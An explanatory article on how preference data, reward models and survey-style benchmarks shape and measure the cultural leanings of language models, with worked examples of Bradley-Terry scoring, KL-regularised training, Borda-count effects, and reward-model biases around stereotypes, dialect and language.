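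Prompting one model for varied answers was therefore more useful than sampling 21 models in the usual way. This fits the earlier finding that leading models give similar answers to open-ended questions. The experiment used a simulated annotator with perfectly one-sided tastes, and GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results. The experiment shows which preferences a model can learn from a dataset, but not whether real users would prefer the adapted model.

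Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in Anthropic's 2022 data. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers.

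The approach has limits. None of the five countries is in Africa, and 40% of the varied sets still had no traditional answer. The two axes also miss many differences between cultures, such as what a guest should bring to a wedding. Because a model writes the alternatives, its "traditional" answer could be an outsider's idea of what traditional people want to hear, and annotators might have rejected it for that reason.

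### Differences within countries

People's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries in the YouGov survey. Most people in each country scored near the balanced midpoint, but a substantial share fell into each of the four corners of the map. A chatbot that gave every Indian user religious comfort and every French user secular comfort would disappoint many people in both countries. Calling the models' default "American" is also too simple, because many Americans in the survey preferred answers that the models rarely gave.

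Some of this spread is probably noise. Each person saw 20 prompts, about seven of them on each of the two axes. Someone who chose at random among the three hand-picked answers to seven prompts would land at least 0.2 from the midpoint about a quarter of the time. The same noise affects the 41% figure, since it moves some people across the line. The survey is therefore better evidence about populations than about any one person's values.

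### Whether a label records a preference

Training on human preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the labels it uses do not record a settled preference. They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions despite having no opinion, or formed one on the spot.

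One PRISM participant saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave the same answer ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these the content gave no basis for a preference, and that in 14 the person was probably weighing different considerations each time. One of the 14 was a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.

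They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators of above-average consistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the others, so inconsistency lowered the average rating instead of cancelling out. Demographic traits and political views explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting from different groups.

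The 18.6% figure is not evidence that the original verdicts were wrong. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent people may just remove lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also accept that many judgements are sound, especially when one answer is clearly better than the other.

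An apparent difference in preferences between countries can mislead in two ways. It might be unstable, which researchers could check by showing the same people the same answers again, but few datasets include such repeats. It might also be stable but come from different interpretations of the question. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If one interpretation is more common in some countries than in others, annotators will appear to disagree about the answers when they are judging them by different criteria. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because each person would be consistent, so researchers would have to ask people how they understood the word.

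A claim such as "Brazilians prefer warmer answers" therefore needs more support than a gap between two national averages. Participants must have seen both warm and cool answers, the gap must persist when they repeat their judgments, and Brazilians must have understood the task the same way as everyone else. The regional rankings in PRISM do not meet this standard. The finding that models seldom offer a traditional answer is better supported, because it concerns what models write and does not depend on how stable people's preferences are.

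### AI judges and written principles

Developers can also have an AI model judge the answers, a practice known as AI feedback. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at $1 to $10 or more, and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent. Many teams without large budgets use AI feedback alone, while the leading companies still pay for human data. The mix of human and AI feedback used to train their latest models is unknown.

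Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. "Bias" here has its statistical meaning, a consistent error in one direction. The rule understates cultural bias in human data, since 20 Americans can also be consistently one-sided. With AI judges, low noise can hide bias. A judge that always favours secular comfort would easily pass a consistency test, and a developer might mistake its consistency for agreement among users. AI judges also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models.

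The best-known way to guide an AI judge is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and training then uses it in two ways:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the final version becomes instruction data.
2. A model sees two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices become preference data.

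When a model judges answers against a constitution, a written set of principles, the judgement moves from annotators to the people who write the principles and the model that applies them. A principle might favour the more compassionate reply to a bereaved user, for example, without specifying whether compassion includes talk of God. The judge's choice then depends on what it learned from its own training text, example answers and earlier annotators. The model trained on those choices can therefore inherit the preferences of people who never saw the constitution.

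One advantage of written principles is that outsiders can read and dispute them, at least when a company publishes them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and Anthropic has experimented with principles written by members of the public. People agree fairly easily on general aims. Participants in PRISM rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. But when Kirk and colleagues asked how important it was for an AI to reflect their own values, the average was 54, with ratings spread widely on either side.

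A newer method replaces general principles with a rubric, a checklist written for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks for museum exhibit suggestions. It requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. A rubric for the bereavement prompt could require the model to find out whether the user would welcome religious comfort, but only if the rubric's author thought to include that requirement.

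## Reward models: what pooled judgements reward

A reward model combines many people's choices into one score per answer, and training then favours the answers that score best. As a result, if a moderate majority of annotators prefer one kind of answer, the finished model can end up giving that kind almost every time.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

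P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the wider the gap, the more likely the higher-scoring response is to be preferred. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose annotators compare two replies to "I'm struggling with a loss". Reply A offers secular comfort, reply B offers religious comfort, and 70% of the annotators prefer A. The score gap that best fits these choices is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

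Two different groups of annotators could produce that gap. In one, each annotator picks A 70% of the time. In the other, 70% of annotators always pick A and 30% always pick B. The Bradley–Terry model describes the first group, in which people share the same tastes but choose a little erratically. Cultural disagreement usually looks more like the second, but both groups produce the same scores.

### From scores to answers

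In the next step, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores without changing too much. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the model before this stage and π is the model in training. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model has never seen and scores too highly. The best possible solution is

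π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled.

With a score gap of ln(7/3), training multiplies the odds of A against B by (7/3)^(1/β). This is how often the model would then give the religious answer, B, from three starting points:

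| β | B starts at 50% | B starts at 95% | B starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 89% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 78% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 22% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

The model reproduces the annotators' 70–30 split only if β = 1 and it starts out writing both answers equally often. With β = 0.1, it ends up giving the majority's answer almost every time, even if it originally wrote B 95% of the time. With β = 1, how often the model originally wrote B affects the result more than the annotators' preferences do. A low starting share is realistic for religious answers because models seldom write them unprompted, and B would then make up about 2% of outputs although 30% of annotators prefer it.

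These figures are for a perfectly trained model, and real training only approximates the solution. Rafailov and colleagues' method, which skips the reward model and trains directly on the preferences, does not avoid the problem, because they designed it to reach the same solution.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, the model would give only the majority opinion. It proposes a different penalty, called preference matching, for prompts that have no single correct answer. The model's outputs would then follow the split in the reward model's scores, so B would stay at 30%. However, everyone who wrote about a loss would get religious comfort three times out of ten, whether or not they were religious.

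### Hidden groups and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's religion or country. They proved that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. With more than two answers, this ranking can put a majority's favourite below another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and that developers choose the pairs of answers evenly at random.

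Suppose a third reply to the bereaved user lists practical steps, such as whom to notify. The religious reply is the first choice of 60% of the annotators, followed by the secular and then the practical one. The other 40% prefer the secular reply, then the practical one, then the religious one.

| Answer | Preferred to religious | Preferred to secular | Preferred to practical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
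| Religious | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Secular | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Practical | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The secular reply gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the religious reply to either alternative. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures gives the secular reply a score about 0.31 higher than the religious one. If the model started out equally likely to give each reply, training with β = 0.1 would leave it giving the religious reply only about 5% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

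The outcome depends on the practical reply, which is nobody's first choice. Without it, the religious reply would have won 60 to 40. The set of answers shown to annotators therefore affects how those answers score against each other. Annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer the religious reply pretended to like the secular reply least, the secular reply's average would fall to 40% and the religious reply would come first.

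Some people would call the secular reply a fair compromise because nobody ranks it last. The Borda count is a respectable voting rule, but developers who train a reward model use it without deliberately choosing it.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Poorer students then miss information they badly need, so that the majority can avoid a small annoyance. Collecting more comparisons would not solve this, because no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone. But a method that did weigh how much people care would give more power to people with extreme views, which also has risks.

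The same researchers showed the effect of pooling in real data, with judgements that differed by criterion rather than by culture. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The rate was 52% for a reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25% for one trained on both.

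### Whose opinions score highest

The mathematics shows what pooling can do, but not which groups' views get high scores. Researchers have tested this directly on open reward models, many of them from 2024 or earlier. The leading companies do not release the reward models they use to train their own products, and those models may behave differently.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Each option went into the reward model as if it were a chatbot's reply, and Yang converted the scores into percentages, as though the reward model were a population answering the survey. The next step was to compare these percentages with the real answers of 60 demographic groups, using

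alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)],

where N is the number of options and W is the average number of steps along the scale that opinions would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other. If the reward model put everything on "strongly agree" and a group all chose "strongly disagree" at the other end of a four-point scale, W would be 3 and the alignment 0. Identical answers give 1.

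How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on which model was tested. On questions from PRISM, which Yang scored with a related measure, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The ranking of the groups varied much less between models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the American surveys. The rankings agreed most for groups defined by income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and much less for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). The best match overall was with people from the American South with less formal education, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views matched poorly.

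This ranking is surprising if one expects reward models to reflect the views of the college-educated workers who labelled much of the early data, but it may partly come from the method. A reward model trained on full paragraphs has little basis for scoring a bare "somewhat agree", and may give every option a similar score. Its percentages would then be close to even, and it would best match the groups whose members disagree most among themselves, whatever their opinions. The result is better evidence that reward models treat groups consistently than that they reflect a Southern outlook.

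Yang also tested whether adding text to the prompt could steer reward models towards the opinions of 180 groups. The added text was a description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a question and answer that revealed the person's group. The effects were very small, and most reward models matched a group's opinions better without the added text. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding "the user lives in Dhaka" to a prompt will make a reward model score wedding plans by Bangladeshi standards. Training may work better than prompting. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 7 points from training on the preferences of particular communities.

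### Stereotypes that cancel out

Yang found stereotyping in reward models too, but it followed no common pattern. A larger test suggests that there is one, and that overall scores hide it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, evaluated 27 models on 2,123 short English contexts, each with one continuation that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. A model with no leaning would score the contradicting sentence higher half the time. These are the results for Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model, converted from the log-odds they report:

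| Type of stereotype | Contradicting sentence scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| Religion | 60 |
| Race | 57 |
| Profession | 42 |
| Gender | 36 |
| All | 49 |

The total looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. Of the 16 purpose-built reward models in the test, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite. For race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven favoured the opposite.

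Reward models that scored high on RewardBench, the standard test, avoided stereotypes about race and religion more often than low scorers did, but not stereotypes about gender. Developers may have worked harder on race and religion, though we can't tell from this evidence. The base model a reward model was built on explained the pattern better than its RewardBench score did. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also finds that reward models built on different base models differ systematically in their values.

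A reward model can also appear unbiased because it favours irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B looked the least biased of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely, but 56% of the time it scored an irrelevant sentence higher than a stereotyped one that fitted the context. Both this preference and the apparent lack of bias disappeared when the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text. A developer who relied on either version of the prompt alone would have been misled.

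### Dialect

Reward models can score the same content differently depending on how it is written. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted all the text into the dialect using grammar and spelling rules that its speakers had checked.

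All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in the converted text, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the errors were serious. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher, but when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher.

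The reward models also scored the converted answers lower than the originals, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training with these scores would therefore push a chatbot to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English.

The result was different on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The two tests are hard to compare because the tweets had no prompts. But people who assessed the spelling rules had rated the converted text only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the penalty may be for odd writing rather than dialect.

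*The Dialect Tax* (2026), a later paper, also found no uniform penalty. Average scores differed significantly between dialects in eight reward models but not in two others, and all ten scored mainstream English higher on some tasks and the African American variety higher on others. The evidence for a drop in accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for lower scores. A reward model that is less accurate on dialect text provides worse guidance for training, even if it doesn't score the dialect lower on average.

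It is less clear what an unbiased reward model should do. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language considered a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. Mirroring a user's dialect could seem respectful to one person and like mimicry to another.

### A benchmark for ten cultures

These tests cover American groups and English text. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a wider test called CARB, with 8,576 items for ten cultures, each represented by a language. It covers everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and idioms. Each item has a prompt, one suitable answer and three unsuitable ones, so guessing would score 25%.

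The evaluation covered ordinary reward models and general chat models prompted to act as judges. Qwen3-235B, a chat model, had the highest average, at 76.5%. Skywork-27B was the best ordinary reward model.

| Model | Type | German (%) | Chinese (%) | Arabic (%) | English (%) | Average of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Chat model | 83.4 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat model | 85.3 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
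| Skywork-27B | Reward model | 78.1 | 74.9 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-70B | Reward model | 75.3 | 71.9 | 66.9 | 77.5 | 71.0 |

The items differ between languages, and the English idiom questions often had several good answers that were hard to tell apart, so the chat models' low English scores do not show that they know less about English-speaking cultures. It is safer to compare models within one language (down a column) than to compare one model's scores across languages (along a row).

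Safety was the easiest subject and values the hardest, with large differences between cultures. The questions about values come from the World Values Survey, so a judge could lose marks for choosing an answer that a sizeable minority in a country gave. A low score on values therefore does not always mean that the judge lacks knowledge of the culture.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested what reward models' scores respond to by editing answers to Arabic, Chinese and Spanish knowledge questions. One edit changed the central cultural fact but kept the name of the culture. The others kept the fact but removed the culture's name, reworded the sentence or changed its language. The first edit should change the score a great deal and the others hardly at all. This was true of the best models, but the scores of weaker ones changed more with the wording, the culture's name or the language than with the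 fact. Such a model might give a high score to a wedding plan that mentions Bangladesh several times but gets the customs wrong.

The choice of reward model affects the chatbot trained with it. The researchers trained the same Llama-based model with 17 different reward models and tested the results on three sets of cultural questions. Differences in the reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for scores on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench. GPT-4o graded two of the three tests, so the results partly reflect its judgements of which answers are culturally suitable. The study also proposes a training method, Think-as-Locals, in which the judge model writes out local criteria before it makes a decision.

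### One answer, different scores in different languages

A reward model can rank answers correctly in every language and still give higher scores to some languages than others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models and four chat models acting as judges on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian were among the lowest. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of the web pages in Common Crawl was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to get higher scores. The models' uncertainty was also higher for text in these languages, but this explained only part of the effect.

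The usual test for reward models misses this because it only checks whether the better of two answers in the same language scores higher. The reward model Skywork-8B passed that test for 93% of the English safety items and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. But when Zhou and colleagues applied the same cut-off score to both languages, 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones were accepted. A company using such a cut-off to block harmful answers would let more of them through in Ukrainian.

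The effect on training is less direct. As Rafailov and colleagues show, adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt leaves the trained model unchanged. If every reply to a Hindi prompt gets the same increase in score, the increase doesn't favour one reply over another. A problem arises if the model can raise its score by replying in a different language from the user's. CARB tests for this with prompts in one language and answers in ten, and two of the reward models it tested favoured English answers. A reward model can therefore score Hindi conversations generously and still favour answers in English.

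### Familiar styles

Scores also depend on which language model's writing an answer resembles. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the one that then led the latest version of RewardBench. They measured the probability that ten language models assigned to each of 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. If Llama assigned an answer a much higher probability than the other models did, for instance, they counted it as written in Llama's style. They then compared these measurements with the reward models' scores.

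Every reward model scored some models' styles higher than others'. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular styles. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in how the answers rank. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn these preferences from preference data written by language models. They could reduce some other biases, such as a preference for short answers, by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, but they think the style bias is too closely tied to content for this to work.

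Favouring certain models' styles may disadvantage people whose writing differs from chatbot prose, although it is not in itself a cultural bias. The same study found that reward models also penalise hedging. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Where people consider it polite to soften a statement, a reward model with this tendency would favour answers that sound blunt. Nobody appears to have tested this across cultures.

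Style bias also affects how far CARB's results can be trusted. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used only the strongest language models to write the suitable answers, and a mixed pool of 24 language models to write the unsuitable ones. A reward model that favoured the style of strong models could therefore pick many of the right answers without knowing anything about the culture. Three people checked a sample of 200 items for each culture and mostly agreed that the answers were labelled correctly, but this does not rule out a difference in style. A fairer test would have people from each culture write both kinds of answer.

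## Measurement: how a model's cultural leaning is tested

Researchers usually infer a chatbot's cultural leaning from its answers, and the kind of question they ask limits what they can conclude.

| Kind of test | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge question | What happens at a turmeric ceremony? | Whether the model knows a fact |
| Survey question | How important is God in your life? | Which population its stated opinions resemble |
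| Open prompt | How should I plan my wedding? | Which culture it assumes |

Each kind of test uses a different proxy for culture, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Questions with right answers

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) describes three widely used knowledge benchmarks. BLEnD covers everyday matters such as food, family and leisure in 16 countries and 13 languages. INCLUDE has nearly 200,000 exam-style questions in 44 languages. CulturalBench has human-written multiple-choice questions about 45 regions. When these tests came out, models did far worse than people on CulturalBench, and their BLEnD scores differed widely between languages with a lot of digital text and those with little.

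Some newer models still miss many local facts. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) generates questions from Wikipedia articles in different languages. Of 108 questions based on Japanese articles, GPT-5 was marked wrong on 79 and Qwen3-235B on 101, though the automatic marking required an exact match and rejected some correct answers. Models did better when the fact was also available in English, but this may be because subjects with an English article are easier.

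Scores also depend on the language of the question. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that accuracy on facts about a given place varied significantly between languages. On *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of cultural sensitivity, models averaged about 47.5% across seven countries in both English and the local languages. However, they did slightly better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly better in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. One possible reason is that a lot of detailed writing about non-European societies is in English. The differences were only 1 to 6 points, so the evidence is weak.

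Quizzes also test only isolated facts. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, compares this to judging a banyan tree by a handful of its leaves.

Surveys can also supply the right answers for a knowledge test. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a study in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in various situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating in each society. The predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models also had trouble telling which societies were stricter, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33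 between predicted and actual ratings. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar pattern for broad values, with models' answers for different countries bunched near the middle of the scale.

Eriksson and colleagues then asked the models for the same ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models gave ratings closer to their own predictions for the United States than to their predictions for any other society, and for the fourth the United States came second. When these default ratings were compared with people's actual answers, however, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th in similarity among the 90 societies.

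### How ten answers become a point on a map

Two studies set the pattern for giving models opinion surveys. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compared a model's answers with those of people in many countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The gaps they found persisted even when the prompt named a country. In 2024, Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map has since become a common way to present such results.

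The map starts from ten survey items. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and qualities to teach children. Researchers turn the answers into a position in four steps:

1. They average each country's answers to each item and express the result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average country.
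2. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the ten numbers that differs most between countries (PC₁). It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible (PC₂).
3. They rescale both sums to match the published map. One recent version uses x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01. A higher x means more emphasis on self-expression over survival, and a higher y means more secular and less traditional values.
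4. They put the model's ten answers through the same calculation, with the weights that came from the countries.

A model that scores 1.5 on the first sum and 0.3 on the second would therefore sit at about (3.10, 0.47). The five GPT models averaged (3.35, 0.50), near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues attributed this position to the training data.

The calculation always produces a point, even if no country has the same combination of answers as the model. Two models at the same point may disagree on several items. Some items, such as "How proud are you to be your nationality?", make little sense for a computer program, so the prompt tells the model to answer as "an average human being". Its reply may be partly a guess about what most people think.

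### How much of a position is noise

A model may give a different answer if someone runs it again or rephrases the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much this matters for 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, on a map built from 88 countries.

They first put each question to each model ten times in the same words, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance element in its word choice. (The companies' own services allowed only limited control of this, and none for Claude, so the results understate the noise in those models.) They then tried 30 wordings of the instructions, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The friendly tone invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the "combative"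 one told it to be direct. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across seeds, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across wordings, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. Above 1, a model's answers vary more with chance and wording than the models differ from each other.

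Mistral-7B, a small French model, was asked to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 across seeds and 3.74 across wordings, while the standard deviation between the models' averages was 1.90. The ratio is therefore (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90, or 3.16. For Qwen2.5-3B, the ratio on the same question was only 0.51.

Three of the 120 model–question pairs had too few answers to calculate a ratio. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, including 14 with a ratio above 2.

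| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular (y) | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
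| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | – | – | 4 of 9 |

The table gives each model's position under the neutral tone. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 map units, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. A model's position can be steady even when some of its answers are unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio above 1 on only one question, yet 25 of 29 alternative wordings changed its answer about homosexuality.

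The ratio is a deliberately strict test. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together, although independent sources of noise partly cancel out. The usual method for independent sources, taking the square root of the sum of their squares, would lower Mistral's ratio from 3.16 to 2.30. The ratio also applies to a single answer. Averaging over many wordings removes some of the noise, but it cannot determine which tone is the right one to use.

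The ratio also compares models with each other, not with countries. If all 12 models leaned strongly in the same direction, σ_culture would be small and the ratios high, even though the shared lean was real. A high ratio is therefore a reason to doubt claims that one model differs from another, but not necessarily claims about models in general.

The models' lean toward self-expression is one general finding that does hold up. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fall in that half of the map, including the four Chinese ones. Their average position, (2.97, 0.59), is only 0.39 units from the one that Tao and colleagues reported. The models are split on the other axis, with six on the secular side and four on the traditional side.

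The precise positions do not replicate. The average is close to the earlier result partly because large differences between models cancel out, with x ranging from 0.88 to 6.05. The answers vary too much to support a claim such as that GPT-4o's values are closer to Denmark's than to Canada's.

Nine of the 12 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for today's leading models. But larger models don't always give steadier answers, since GPT-4o's answers varied much more than GPT-4o-mini's.

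### AceGPT, the Arabic model with no position

AceGPT-7B could have helped test whether training data determines a model's position, because its developers trained it further on Arabic text. If training data does, AceGPT might be expected to sit closer to Arab countries than other models do. But Nguyen and Ahmad place a model only if it answers all ten questions, and AceGPT gave no usable answer about national pride in any of the 30 wordings. Llama3.1-8B also has no position, because it refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion. These two questions are among those that separate cultures most clearly and those that safety training is most likely to make a model avoid.

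For illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This put the model at about (0.5, 1.5). Its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and no Arab country was nearby. They present this as a sign that Arabic training did not move the model towards Arab values, but warn that the position itself is not valid.

The AceGPT case can prove very little, because it involves one small model answering in English, a language that its extra training was not meant to improve. Many of its other answers were also missing. It gave a usable rating of the importance of God for only 4 of the 30 wordings, and its answers on abortion had the highest ratio in the study, at 5.56. Testing whether the Arabic training changed its answers would also require a comparison with the same model before that training. The case does show that Arabic training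 doesn't guarantee a measurable Arab outlook, but not that such training has no effect.

### When the format decides the answer

Nguyen and Ahmad varied the instructions around each question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) varied the answer options in 180 questions from the set that Durmus and colleagues had compiled. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers of five leading models of the time by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

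Adding a neutral option can remove an apparent bias. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, and its answers produced a ranking when it had to favour one side. When they added "No preference" to the options, it chose that every time. The ranking therefore depended on forcing a choice, but the model may still have a leaning, since developers may have trained it to give the polite answer to such a direct question.

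Researchers also told models to answer as people from a particular country. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from each other. Automatically improved prompts reduced this to 1.9 times. By this measure, Nigerian answers would usually predict Japanese ones better than a model told to answer as a Japanese person would. Some of the gap may come from how it is calculated, because a national average tends to be moderate while a model has to pick one option.

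One way around these problems is to examine the ordinary advice that models give. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave three models ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, in prompts for users from ten countries. Two other AI models rated how individualist the advice was on a scale from 1 to 5. The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than answers to the World Values Survey in the same countries, with the largest gap in Nigeria. On workplace dilemmas, however, the models advised slightly more deference to managers than the survey answers suggest.

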